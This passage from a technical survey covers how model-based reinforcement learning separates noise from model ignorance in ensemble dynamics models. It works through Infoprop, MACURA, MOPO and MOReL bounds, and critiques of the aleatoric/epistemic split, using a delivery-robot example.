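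They also give a reason to interpret the epistemic part as expected model error. If the real environment were a random draw from the posterior, the expected squared difference between its average cost and the model's prediction would equal the variance of the row averages. For an ensemble, this holds only if the members are a fair sample of the environments consistent with the data, which their training does not guarantee.

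### When too few rollouts make noise look like ignorance

Each row average comes from a limited number of rollouts, so the averages differ even if the models are identical. PETS splits 20 trajectories among five members, so each gets four. If the noise variance is 0.40, as at the end of the hall, the average of four trajectories has a variance of 0.40/4 = 0.10. Five identical members would therefore appear to have an epistemic variance of about 0.10, when the true value is zero.

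This spurious epistemic uncertainty is proportional to the noise. An agent that explores wherever the epistemic estimate is highest could therefore keep returning to the noisiest places, which separating the two kinds of uncertainty is meant to prevent. PETS avoids this problem because its planner uses only the average reward. The one-step formulas avoid it too, because each network outputs its mean directly instead of requiring an estimate from samples.

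The correction is to subtract the share of the noise that remains in the averages:

$$\widehat{\text{epistemic}} = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m}\left(\bar c_m - \bar c\right)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\,\widehat{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The last term uses the average of the sample variances within the rows, each computed with $N-1$ in the denominator. In the example, the result is 0.10 − 0.40/4 = 0 on average. Statisticians make the same subtraction in the analysis of variance to separate real differences between groups from scatter within them. Depeweg and colleagues' formula omits this correction, so their epistemic part includes one $N$th of the noise. This error is small if $N$ is large.

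The corrected estimate is unbiased but still imprecise. With normally distributed noise, five members and four trajectories each, it has a standard error of about 0.08 when the members agree perfectly, so it cannot reliably detect an epistemic variance below about 0.16. It can also be negative, and rounding negative values up to zero makes it too high on average again. Running 100 trajectories per member would reduce the bias to 0.004 without any correction. Using the same random numbers for every member takes less computation. Identical members then produce identical averages, and most of the noise cancels if the members are similar.

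### Moment matching

Moment matching replaces the distribution of possible states at each step with a single normal distribution that has the same mean and variance, which avoids having to follow many separate trajectories. PILCO used this method to propagate the uncertainty of its Gaussian process. Chua and colleagues tested a version for ensembles, which still estimates the mean and variance from samples. They also tested a compromise called distribution sampling, which fits a normal distribution to the ensemble members' predictions for each trajectory separately, so the noise can still spread the trajectories into several clusters.

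If half the trajectories pass a pillar one metre to the left and half pass it one metre to the right, the distribution produced by moment matching peaks at the pillar. Moment matching also merges noise and disagreement between models into one variance. The next prediction starts from that distribution, so the two can no longer be separated. Yarin Gal and colleagues found in 2016 that moment matching could nevertheless help an agent learn from less data. They suggested that it smooths the objective and discourages plans with several very different outcomes, though Chua and colleagues consider the reason unclear.

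Sharma and Precup do the calculation with a formula instead of samples, but only for one step at a time. Their agent learns a value function $V$, which estimates the return from each state, by repeatedly adjusting it towards the reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. The average runs over a normal distribution with the ensemble's mean $\bar\mu$ and total variance $\sigma^2_{\text{tot}}$. To make this average computable, they build $V$ from bell-shaped bumps with fixed centres and widths and learn only their heights. For a bump of height 1 with centre $c$ and width $w$, the average in one dimension is

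$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-(s'-c)^2/2w^2}\right] = \frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2 + \sigma^2_{\text{tot}}}}\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\bar\mu - c)^2}{2\,(w^2 + \sigma^2_{\text{tot}})}\right)$$

Uncertainty lowers and widens the bump. For a bump one metre wide, centred on the predicted mean, the average is 0.575 in state A of the earlier example, where nearly all the uncertainty is noise, and 0.574 in state B, where nearly all of it is disagreement. The method therefore accounts for the amount of uncertainty but not its kind.

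The formula avoids sampling error. In an illustration with two actions worth 0.057 and 0.025, a planner that averaged over a handful of sampled next states often chose the worse action. On a simulated pendulum with noisy observations, the formula also led to higher returns than averages over 4 or 16 samples. But the number of bumps needed grows quickly with the number of state variables. Sharma and Precup also query the model only at states and actions that the agent has experienced, partly to limit model exploitation. Uncertainty about the distant future therefore enters only indirectly, through repeated updates to the value function, and the method does not show how a model's errors would accumulate over a long rollout.

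### Infoprop

Frauenknecht and colleagues designed Infoprop in 2025 to produce rollouts that are only as noisy as the environment and to record epistemic uncertainty separately. Each prediction takes four steps, which are easiest to follow for a single state variable.

First, Infoprop fuses the $B$ members into one estimate of the environment's distribution:

$$\bar\sigma^2 = \left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b} \frac{1}{\sigma_b^2}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \bar\mu = \bar\sigma^2\, \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b} \frac{\mu_b}{\sigma_b^2}$$

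Members that predict less noise get more weight. The formula is covariance intersection, which engineers use to combine readings from sensors whose errors may be correlated in unknown ways. Treating the members as independent sensors would wrongly divide the noise variance by five, because combining five predictions doesn't make the environment less random.

Second, it estimates the epistemic variance from the spread of the members' means around the fused mean:

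$$\sigma_\Delta^2 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b}\left(\mu_b - \bar\mu\right)^2$$

Third, it picks a member at random and draws a sample $\hat s$ from it, as in trajectory sampling. It treats this sample as the environment's next state plus an error with variance $\sigma_\Delta^2$, like a message received over a noisy channel.

Fourth, it infers the environment's state from the sample with a Kalman update, the standard way to estimate a signal from a noisy measurement:

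$$K = \frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2 + \sigma_\Delta^2}, \qquad \tilde\mu = \bar\mu + K\left(\hat s - \bar\mu\right), \qquad \tilde\sigma^2 = (1-K)\,\bar\sigma^2$$

The rollout continues from a random draw with mean $\tilde\mu$ and variance $\tilde\sigma^2$. If the members' means agree, $K$ is 1 and the model's sample is used unchanged. If disagreement is much larger than noise, $K$ is close to 0 and the sample has almost no influence. Over many samples, the next state has mean $\bar\mu$ and variance $\bar\sigma^2$, so the rollout no longer includes the disagreement. Drawing directly from the fused distribution would have nearly the same effect, but as Frauenknecht and colleagues note in their 2026 overview, one cannot tell from that distribution alone how far to trust it.

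The leftover variance $\tilde\sigma^2$ fills this gap. It measures how uncertain the environment's next state remains once the model's sample is known. Infoprop converts it into bits with an entropy formula, in which $\delta$ is the resolution at which one wants to know the state:

$$H = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(2\pi e\,\tilde\sigma^2\right) - \log_2 \delta$$

The sum of these entropies along a rollout is the total information lost. It measures how uncertain one would still be about the environment's trajectory after seeing the model's trajectory.

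The table shows the results of the formulas for states A and B with a resolution of 1 cm. The last column shows a version of state B in which every member predicts a variance of 0.0004. For comparison, the last row gives the geometric Jensen-Shannon score from the previous section.

| Quantity | State A | State B | State B with less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused noise variance $\bar\sigma^2$ | 2.00 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
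| Epistemic variance $\sigma_\Delta^2$ | 0.02 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Weight $K$ on the model's sample | 0.990 | 0.020 | 0.0002 |
| Leftover variance $\tilde\sigma^2$ | 0.0198 | 0.0392 | 0.0004 |
| Information lost, in bits | 5.86 | 6.35 | 3.05 |
| Geometric Jensen-Shannon score | 0.003 | 15.6 | 1,560 |

If the model's sample is 3.0, the rollout continues from about 2.98 in state A and from about 1.04 in state B. The members' predictions in state B range from −1 to 3, but the next states in the rollout cluster around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Infoprop has replaced an obvious disagreement with a precise average that may be wrong. The quality of the simulated data therefore depends on the rule that ends the rollout.

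### A limit on the measured loss

The leftover variance can also be written as

$$\tilde\sigma^2 = \frac{\bar\sigma^2\,\sigma_\Delta^2}{\bar\sigma^2 + \sigma_\Delta^2}$$

This is never larger than the estimated noise variance, however much the ensemble members disagree. State B has a hundred times as much epistemic variance as state A but loses only half a bit more information. If the predicted noise in state B falls to 0.0004, its measured loss drops below that of state A, even though the members disagree as much as before.

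Infoprop has no separate rule for such nearly noiseless systems. It sets its stopping thresholds from the losses measured on recorded data, which helps if the ensemble members' disagreement on that data is much smaller than the noise they predict. The leftover variance then starts low and has room to rise when the rollout leaves the data. There is usually some room even with a deterministic simulator, because the predicted variance includes fitting error. This approach is weakest when noise varies greatly across the environment. For example, data recorded in a noisy corridor can raise the threshold so high that a rollout in an unfamiliar room with little noise never reaches it.

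Another problem is that the entropy formula goes to minus infinity when the members agree perfectly, although Frauenknecht and colleagues describe the loss as zero in that case. At a resolution of 1 cm, the loss turns negative once the leftover standard deviation is below about 0.24 cm, so the resolution has to be fine enough to keep the losses positive.

### Infoprop's two assumptions

Infoprop gives more weight to members that predict less noise. This is safe if no member underestimates the noise, as Infoprop assumes, because even the lowest prediction is then high enough. Otherwise, the fused estimate is weighted towards the overconfident members. In state C of the earlier example, the members predict the same mean but variances from 0.5 to 4. The fused variance is 1.2, compared with an ordinary average of 2.0. Because the means are equal, the leftover variance is zero despite the large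 differences in predicted noise.

Infoprop also assumes that the ensemble members share no bias, so that their errors average out. In the hall example, its rollouts end near 20 metres with a standard deviation of 0.63 metres, which is correct if the robot moves one metre per command. If the robot moves 1.2 metres per command, it ends up at 24 metres, and hardly any simulated trajectory comes close. A bias that all members share equally is worse, because the members then agree and Infoprop records no loss.

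Both assumptions need to hold only where the model is sufficiently accurate, which Infoprop defines as the region where the measured loss stays below a limit. This is partly circular, because a bias shared by the ensemble members keeps the measured loss low and lets the rollout continue.

Frauenknecht and colleagues support the assumptions with a random walk. The state is a single number that starts at 0, and each step adds a random action with variance 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. They trained an ensemble of five networks, each with one hidden layer of two neurons, and compared 1,000 simulated trajectories of 100 steps with 1,000 real ones. Drawing a new ensemble member at each step made the trajectories spread far too widely. Infoprop's trajectories spread only slightly more than the real ones and showed no substantial bias. This is good evidence that disagreement can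 inflate the apparent noise and that Infoprop can remove it. But the dynamics are only a sum, and the simulated trajectories start where the real ones do, so the test provides little evidence about shared errors in unfamiliar states.

### When to end a rollout

One way to limit the damage from model error is to end a rollout at the first step that is too uncertain. MACURA, the 2024 algorithm by Frauenknecht and colleagues, does this with the geometric Jensen-Shannon score. It starts many rollouts in parallel from states the agent has visited in the real environment and draws a new ensemble member at each step. If the score reaches a threshold, MACURA discards that transition and ends the rollout, so rollouts can be long where the model is reliable and short elsewhere. MACURA builds on MBPO, the 2019 algorithm by Michael Janner and colleagues, which gives all rollouts the same length at a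 given stage of training. Pan and colleagues had already made the length depend on uncertainty in 2020, but they ranked simulated transitions by uncertainty rather than comparing each with a threshold.

MACURA sets the threshold from the first step of each rollout, since the model should be fairly reliable at states it was trained on. It takes the 95th percentile of the first-step scores, averages this over all rounds so far, and multiplies the average by a factor that the user tunes for each task. The threshold usually falls as the model improves. MACURA also caps rollouts at ten steps, because small errors can add up to a large one even if no single step crosses the threshold. The method's return bound loosens as rollouts get longer for the same reason.

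Infoprop adds a limit on the accumulated loss, which lets it allow up to 100 steps. Each time it retrains the model, it computes each state variable's one-step loss for every recorded transition. A rollout ends if any variable's loss in a single step exceeds the 99th percentile of these values, or if that variable's accumulated loss exceeds 100 times the 1st percentile. A rollout can therefore last 100 steps if every step is as precise as the best 1% of the recorded data, and fewer if the steps are less precise.

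If the 1st percentile is 3 bits, for example, the total limit is 300 bits. A rollout would use this up after 51 steps like those in state A, or 47 like those in state B. The total limit therefore barely distinguishes noise from ignorance here, and the single-step limit can separate the two states only if it falls within the half bit between them. The allowed length also depends on the resolution. At 1 mm instead of 1 cm, it rises to 68 steps for state A and 65 for state B.

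The two methods behave in opposite ways when the ensemble members predict very little noise but still disagree. MACURA's score rises a hundredfold between the last two columns of the table, so the rollout ends early, perhaps because of differences too small to matter. Infoprop's loss falls by more than three bits, so the rollout may continue even though the members' predictions are metres apart.

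## What can be proved about the split and about acting cautiously

MACURA and Infoprop both use the model until its measured uncertainty gets too high. Several theorems support this kind of caution by bounding how far a policy's return in the environment can fall below its return in the model. They all assume a known bound on the model's error, but an ensemble only estimates that error.

### How one-step errors add up in the return

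Suppose the same policy runs in the environment and in the model, starting from the same state. The error of one prediction is the total variation distance between the model's distribution over next states and the true one, which is the largest difference in probability that the two give to any event. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$ for every state and action, one can draw the real and the simulated next state jointly so that they coincide with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The two trajectories earn the same reward as long as they stay together. The probability that they have separated by step $t$ is at most $t\epsilon$, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected rewards at step $t$ differ by at most $t\epsilon$. Writing $\eta$ for the expected return in the environment and $\hat\eta$ for the one in the model, discounting and adding up these differences gives

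$$|\eta - \hat\eta| \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, t\,\epsilon \;=\; \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 to analyse exploration, bounds the gap between a policy's predicted and true returns. With a discount of 0.99 and a total variation error of 0.01 per step, the gap can be as large as 99. The largest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so under this bound a policy with a predicted return of 99 could earn nothing. Yet an error of 0.01 is small, equal to the distance between two normal distributions with the same spread whose means differ by 2.5% of a standard deviation.

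Part of the problem is the crude estimate $t\epsilon$, which exceeds 1 after a hundred steps, although a probability cannot. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replace it with $1-(1-\epsilon)^t$, which reduces the gap in the example to about 49.7. They also prove that no further improvement is possible. Their worst case has two states, one with a reward of 1 at every step and one with no reward. One system stays in the first state forever, while the other has a 1% chance per step of moving permanently to the second. If the real system is the one that can move, the model predicts a return of 100 but the agent gets about 50.

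| Error per step | Classic bound on the gap | Tight bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

An agent that optimises its policy in the model can do worse than the best policy by twice the gap, because the model's value estimate may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one. At an error of 0.01, even the tight bound then allows a loss of 99.5 out of 100. A guarantee for the whole environment therefore needs far more accuracy than anyone can expect from a neural network, and the bounds researchers use in practice account for which states the policy visits.

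### Subtracting a penalty

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) starts from an exact expression for the gap $\hat\eta - \eta$. Let $V(s')$ be the policy's value in the real environment from state $s'$, and let $G(s,a)$ be the average of $V(s')$ over the model's next states minus its average over the environment's. Replacing the model's steps with the environment's one at a time turns a model rollout into a real trajectory, and each replacement changes the return by one such term. So $\hat\eta - \eta$ equals $\gamma$ times the expected discounted sum of $G$ along the policy's rollouts in the model. Model errors at state-action pairs that these rollouts never visit don't affect the gap.

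The agent cannot compute $G$, because $V$ depends on the unknown environment. But with rewards between 0 and 1, $V$ lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $G$ is at most the total variation distance divided by $1-\gamma$. Suppose a score $u(s,a)$ is never smaller than that distance. Then the agent can subtract an uncertainty penalty from every simulated reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

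The penalised return in the model is then never higher than the real return. From this, Yu and colleagues derive a guarantee for the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises the penalised return:

$$\eta(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \max_\pi \left\{\eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\right\}$$

Here $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of $u$ along the rollouts of $\pi$ in the model. The result follows because the real return of $\hat\pi$ is at least its penalised return, which is at least the penalised return of any other policy $\pi$. The penalised return of $\pi$ is below its real return by at most $2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$: up to $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$ from the model's possible underestimate of the return, and $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$ from the penalty.

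Suppose the delivery robot's data come from a policy that uses a familiar corridor and earns 60, and that $u$ adds up to 0.02 along that route. The discount is 0.99, so $\lambda$ is 99, and the theorem guarantees a return of at least $60 - 2 \times 99 \times 0.02$, or about 56. A shortcut through the unvisited room would earn 80, but if $u$ adds up to 0.3 along it, the guaranteed return is only about 21. If $u$ added up to 0.1, the guarantee would be about 60. Under the theorem, the agent can therefore take routes outside the data when the expected gain is large enough. The guaranteed return is also not much lower than that of the policy that collected the data, since the model should be accurate along the routes that policy took.

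The penalty prescribed by the theory is severe. A score of 0.01 leads to a penalty of 0.99 per step, which cancels nearly the whole reward. If the error is the same everywhere, the penalty is as uninformative as the simulation lemma. It helps only if errors are tiny on some routes and large on others. Total variation is also a harsh measure for a nearly deterministic robot, because two precise predictions a centimetre apart may hardly overlap. Yu and colleagues offer an alternative based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For deterministic dynamics, it is the distance between the predicted and the real next state. This alternative assumes that nearby states have similar values, which they say is generally impossible to verify. The assumption would fail at the edge of a staircase, where nearby states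 can have very different values.

### Confining the model to a region

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, cut the unreliable part out of the model instead. They call a state and action known if one can guarantee that the model's total variation error there is at most $\alpha$, and unknown otherwise. In the modified model, any unknown action leads to a halting state, which the agent never leaves and which pays the lowest possible reward forever. If the starting states are known, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and halting pays 0, their theorem becomes

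$$\eta - \frac{\gamma\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2} - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T}\right]}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \eta_{\text{halt}} \;\le\; \eta + \frac{\gamma\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\eta_{\text{halt}}$ is the return in the modified model and $T$ is the number of steps before the policy first takes an unknown action in the real environment. The right-hand side prevents model exploitation, since the modified model can overrate a policy only by the error it makes in the known region. The left-hand side gives the cost of caution. At a discount of 0.99, a good policy that enters unknown territory after 50 steps may lose up to 60.5 points in the agent's estimate, while one that does so after 300 steps loses at most 4.9.

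The term with $\alpha$ is the same as in the simulation lemma, so an error of 0.01 inside the known region still allows a gap of 99. With halting, the model needs to be accurate only inside the known region, but it must be just as accurate there as it would be without halting.

Kidambi and colleagues also prove that some loss is unavoidable. For discounts of at least 0.95, they construct environments in which the best policy spends a small fraction of its time on actions missing from the dataset, and any policy learned from that dataset falls short by an amount proportional to this fraction. With unlimited data, the upper bound on MOReL's loss matches this shortfall up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. MOReL's loss therefore scales almost optimally, but the two factors together come to about 37 at a discount of 0.99, so the theorem doesn't rule out a method that loses much less.

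Later papers vary the construction. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a similar guarantee for a version that also learns the reward and uses an easier-to-compute definition of the known region. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the rollout with a reward of zero instead of a large negative one, and uses the range of possible values to bound the effect. A reward of zero can encourage halting when the other rewards are negative. For example, if a robot loses one point for every step until it delivers its parcel, zero is the best reward available, so stopping in an unknown state would look attractive.

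MACURA's theorem applies to short rollouts that start from recorded states. Frauenknecht and colleagues compare the return along such a rollout in the model with the return under the true dynamics, both cut off as soon as either trajectory is about to leave a region $\mathcal{E}$. If the error inside $\mathcal{E}$ is at most $\epsilon$ and the cut-off comes at step $T$, then

$$\eta \;\ge\; \hat\eta - 2\,r_{\max} \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\,(t+1)\,\epsilon$$

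With a maximum reward of 1, a discount of 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the loss over ten steps is at most about 1.0 out of a possible 9.6. Over 100 steps, it is at most about 54 out of 63. This supports MACURA's limit of ten steps and shows that rollouts as long as Infoprop's need a region where the model is much more accurate. The theorem applies only up to the cut-off, so it does not bound the return of the whole task.

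The algorithm departs from the theorem in two ways. It cannot compute the region where the error is small, so it uses the region where the ensemble members agree. It also cannot observe when the real trajectory would have left the region, so it stops when the simulated one does, on the assumption that the two stay close.

### From one-step variance to the variance of the value

Another line of theory estimates how uncertain the agent should be about the value of a state. In a Bayesian treatment, the agent has a posterior distribution over possible dynamics, and the state's value depends on which dynamics are the true ones. The variance of this value under the posterior is the epistemic uncertainty about the return. It excludes the randomness of individual trajectories because each value is already an average over trajectories. Computing this variance directly would require evaluating the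 policy in many sampled environments.

*The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2017), by Brendan O'Donoghue and colleagues, introduced a recursion that bounds this variance. An ordinary Bellman equation computes the value of a state from the immediate reward and the average value of the next state. An uncertainty Bellman equation does the same with variance in place of reward. For a fixed policy, a later version by Zhou and colleagues is

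$$W(s) = \gamma^2\, w(s) + \gamma^2 \sum_{s'} \bar p(s' \mid s)\, W(s')$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average of the plausible dynamics. The local term $w(s)$ is the variance of the expected next-state value across the plausible dynamics, with state values averaged over the posterior. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, show that $W$ is generally too high because it includes some of the environment's randomness as well as epistemic uncertainty. They derive a smaller local term that makes the recursion exact.

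The numbers in their toy problem can describe a robot on a two-stage route. It reaches a junction with probability 0.6 or 0.7, and from there reaches a goal worth 100 with probability 0.4 or 0.5. All four combinations are equally plausible, and there is no discounting. The value of the start is then 24, 28, 30 or 35, with a variance of 15.7. The recursion of Zhou and colleagues gives 21.3, which is 36% too high. The value of the junction is 40 or 50, with a variance of 25, and the recursion multiplies that variance by the average probability of reaching the junction, 0.65. But in any one environment, the value of the start is the value of the junction multiplied by that environment's probability of reaching it, so the variance should be multiplied by the square of the probability, which averages 0.425. The difference comes from noise in whether the robot reaches the junction, and it disappears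 if the environment and the policy are deterministic.

Both versions assume that learning about one state and action gives the agent no information about any other, and that the agent never visits a state twice in an episode. Neural networks violate the first assumption badly, so an equation that gives an upper bound under these assumptions can give an estimate that is far too low in practice. In the earlier example of the long hall, where each ensemble member repeats its error at every step, the estimate would be twenty times too low.

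Luis and colleagues found a further problem when they replaced the table of states with neural networks. The local term was often around 0.001 even where separately trained value networks disagreed widely. It measures how much the average value changes between the predicted next states, and that average can be nearly flat. They used the variance across the value networks instead, which gives an upper bound on the variance of the value with unlimited samples from the true posterior, but is another ensemble estimate with only a handful of networks.

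### Why disagreement does not bound the error

MOPO's guarantee requires a score that is never smaller than the model's error, and MOReL's requires a region where the error can be certified as small. Yu and colleagues assume that an oracle supplies MOPO's score, and acknowledge that the one in their experiments "lacks theoretical guarantees". *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes MOPO's practical penalty as a heuristic that stands in for the theoretical bound. For MOReL, Kidambi and colleagues replace the certificate in practice with a tuned threshold on ensemble disagreement.

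Simple algebra shows why the substitution is risky. If $\mu^*$ is the true mean of the next state, the members' average squared error is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_b (\mu_b - \mu^*)^2 \;=\; (\bar\mu - \mu^*)^2 + \frac{1}{B}\sum_b (\mu_b - \bar\mu)^2$$

The last term is the variance of the means, the usual measure of disagreement. The members' average squared error equals this variance plus the squared error of the ensemble's average prediction, so disagreement is only a lower bound on that error, whereas the theorems need an upper bound. Large disagreement proves that some members are wrong, but members that agree can still all be wrong.

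Ensemble members that share a wrong assumption can agree closely and still be wrong. Suppose a robot's stopping distance in metres is the square of its speed in metres per second, and that it has recorded many stops at speeds spread evenly between 0 and 1. Five straight-line models, each fitted to a different bootstrap sample, will all predict a distance close to the speed minus one sixth. At 3 metres per second they predict about 2.8 metres, while the true distance is 9. More data from the same speed range makes the models agree more closely without reducing this error.

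A neural network could fit this curve within the data, and Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that every member has enough capacity to represent the true dynamics. But capacity does not determine how a network extrapolates. A network built from the common ReLU units, which are linear on each side of a kink, becomes a straight line far enough from the data, so all five members may still underestimate the distance. Such a shared bias also undermines Frauenknecht and colleagues' assumption that the ensemble is unbiased inside the trusted region.

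This kind of error occurs when the true distribution lies outside the set the learner can represent. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) count it as a source of epistemic uncertainty. They add that it is hard to treat formally and that analyses often omit it.

Under the stronger assumption that five members and the environment are all independent draws from the same posterior, the true mean is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of the six values. Even with this ideal ensemble, the true mean would lie outside the range of the members' predictions with probability $2/6$, or one third, and reducing this to 5% would take 39 members. For finite sets of states and actions, Kidambi and colleagues prove that with enough independent recorded trajectories, MOReL's policy is very likely to be almost as good as the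 one that collected the data. The required number grows with the inverse square of the lowest visit frequency, so an action that takes up 0.1% of the agent's time requires on the order of a million trajectories. Yu and colleagues cite a classical result that bootstrap ensembles estimate a population mean consistently. Neither result bounds the error of a neural network away from its data, where the agent most needs a bound.

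### Noise depends on what the agent observes

These difficulties concern whether a measured score reflects ignorance. Another objection is that the distinction between ignorance and noise has no fixed meaning in the first place. The moisture sensor that made the delivery robot's slips predictable is an example of a general rule. If $z$ is a variable that the agent does not observe, the noise in its model is

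$$\operatorname{Var}(s' \mid s,a) = \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\operatorname{Var}(s' \mid s,a,z)\right] + \operatorname{Var}_z\!\left(\mathbb{E}[s' \mid s,a,z]\right)$$

The last term is aleatoric while $z$ is hidden and disappears once the agent observes $z$. Wimmer and colleagues accordingly list inputs too limited to explain the outcome as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, along with measurement error and physical randomness.

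The choice of model has a similar effect, because the predicted variance includes fitting error. In the stopping example, likelihood training would make every straight-line model predict noise of about 7 centimetres (root mean square), although the environment has none.

Besides causing uncertainty to be mislabelled, a hidden variable can make an agent that plans many steps ahead underestimate how uncertain its predictions are. Suppose the corridor floor is wet on one day in ten, and that on a wet day every command moves the robot half a metre instead of one. A model that sees only position and command learns the correct distribution for each step, with a variance of 0.0225. If it treats the slips as independent, it predicts a variance of 0.45 after 20 commands. But the robot actually ends up at either 10 or 20 metres, so the variance is 9.0. The robot could infer from its first slip how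 far later commands will move it that day, yet a one-step split classifies all of this uncertainty as irreducible.

Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen made the general argument in a 2009 paper on engineering risk. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. They also warned that unrecognised epistemic uncertainty can create dependence between events that look independent, as it does with the wet days. They still considered the distinction useful to engineers for deciding where more effort could help, provided that the engineers specify which model and measurements they mean. The same reasoning applies to a robot with fixed sensors and a fixed network architecture. The noise is well defined relative to these, even if the network does not learn it correctly.

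### Axioms that mutual information violates

Wimmer and colleagues list properties that any measure of uncertainty should have and find that the entropy split lacks several of them. Their analysis covers outcomes from a finite set, such as whether a door opens on command. Suppose one robot has no information about the door and treats every probability of opening between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Another assigns probability one half to the door being permanently locked and one half to it being permanently unlocked. Both predict that the door will open with probability one half, so the total entropy is one bit in each case.

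One axiom requires epistemic uncertainty to be greatest for the robot that knows nothing, but mutual information is only 0.28 bits for that robot and 1 bit for the other robot. Another axiom requires epistemic uncertainty to stay the same when a belief shifts without changing its spread. Mutual information violates this axiom too, because it is 0.03 bits for a belief split between opening probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, but 0.11 bits for one split between 0.8 and 1.0. The variance of the predicted probabilities satisfies the second axiom but not the first, since it is 0.083 for the robot that knows nothing and 0.25 for the other robot.

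The violations count against mutual information only if one accepts the axioms, and there is a case for rejecting them. The second robot would learn everything from a single attempt to open the door, while the first would learn much less. Mutual information correctly ranks the robots by how much they would learn from the next observation, which is the quantity an exploring agent needs. Michael Kirchhof and colleagues argued in 2025 that popular definitions of the two uncertainties contradict each other, as they do in the door example. The second robot's epistemic uncertainty is as large as possible if the term means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but small if it means the number of hypotheses that remain.

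The objection to the aleatoric part is harder to answer. For the robot that knows nothing, this part is 0.72 bits, but that number is an average over the robot's beliefs. The true value is 0 if the door always opens and 1 if it opens half the time. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty compromises the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and that the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. One can defend the estimate as the learner's current best guess, but then the two parts do not come from separate sources, even though they sum to the total. Proposed replacements include measures computed separately for each possible outcome, in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), and measures derived from scoring rules, in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024). The axioms do not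 carry over directly to dynamics models, which predict continuous states, because no uniform distribution over an unbounded range exists to represent complete ignorance. The objection to the aleatoric estimate does carry over, because the mean of the members' predicted variances is also an average over beliefs that may be wrong.

### What further data would change

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are used for too many quantities. Researchers use "aleatoric" for the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the data used to evaluate the model, the average entropy of the members' predictions, and the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, which can all differ. Mutual information is only an estimate of how much more data would reduce predictive uncertainty in the long run, and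 in some cases a poor one. The ignorant robot's estimate is 0.28 bits, but enough attempts would reduce its uncertainty by a whole bit if the door always opens, and not at all if it opens half the time.

One proposal starts from a decision and the loss that each outcome would bring. It defines uncertainty as the loss the agent expects from its best action, given its beliefs. If the action is to predict a number and the loss is the squared error, the uncertainty is the variance. If the action is to state a probability distribution and the loss is the negative log probability given to the outcome, the uncertainty is the entropy. Whether to split the variance or the entropy therefore depends on the agent's purpose. The reducible part is how much the agent expects its loss to fall after collecting more data in a specified way.

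Suppose the delivery robot can take a detour of 3 minutes or a shortcut that takes 1 minute if a door is unlocked and 9 if it is locked, and the two are equally likely. The shortcut takes 5 minutes on average, so the robot chooses the detour and expects to lose 3 minutes. If it could check the door first, it would expect to lose 2 minutes, so one minute of its uncertainty is reducible. If the detour took 30 seconds, checking would save no time, because the robot would take the detour whatever it found. The mutual information between the door's state and the shortcut's duration is one bit in both cases.

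On this view, a decision-maker needs to know which data it could collect and whether they would change what it does, but it does not need to settle what randomness is. This also answers Young's complaint, since the definition specifies a way of collecting data. Reducible uncertainty can still be distinguished from irreducible uncertainty, but the distinction depends on the particular decision, method of data collection and learning procedure. The drawback is that the agent has to predict how its own beliefs would change, which for a neural network means retraining on data it does not have. Mutual information remains an approximation that takes little computation, and Bickford Smith and colleagues accept it as a rough guide to the short-run value of data.

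The proposal does not solve the problem of shared errors. An agent computes its expected loss from its own beliefs, and Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that the best action under those beliefs can be a bad one in reality. If all five models of the stopping distance agree, the robot will expect no benefit from a test at 3 metres per second, even if they are all wrong. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) addresses this by adding a bias term to the variance and entropy terms, so that the total also reflects how far the beliefs are from the truth. For an ensemble, the corresponding term is the squared error of the average prediction. An agent cannot calculate this error from the members' predictions, and researchers can measure it only where they know the true dynamics or can observe the outcome.

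## Tests against known noise

Estimates of noise are easier to check than estimates of model error, because an experimenter who generates the data can choose how much noise to add and then compare the model's aleatoric estimate with that amount.

### Two curves and a river

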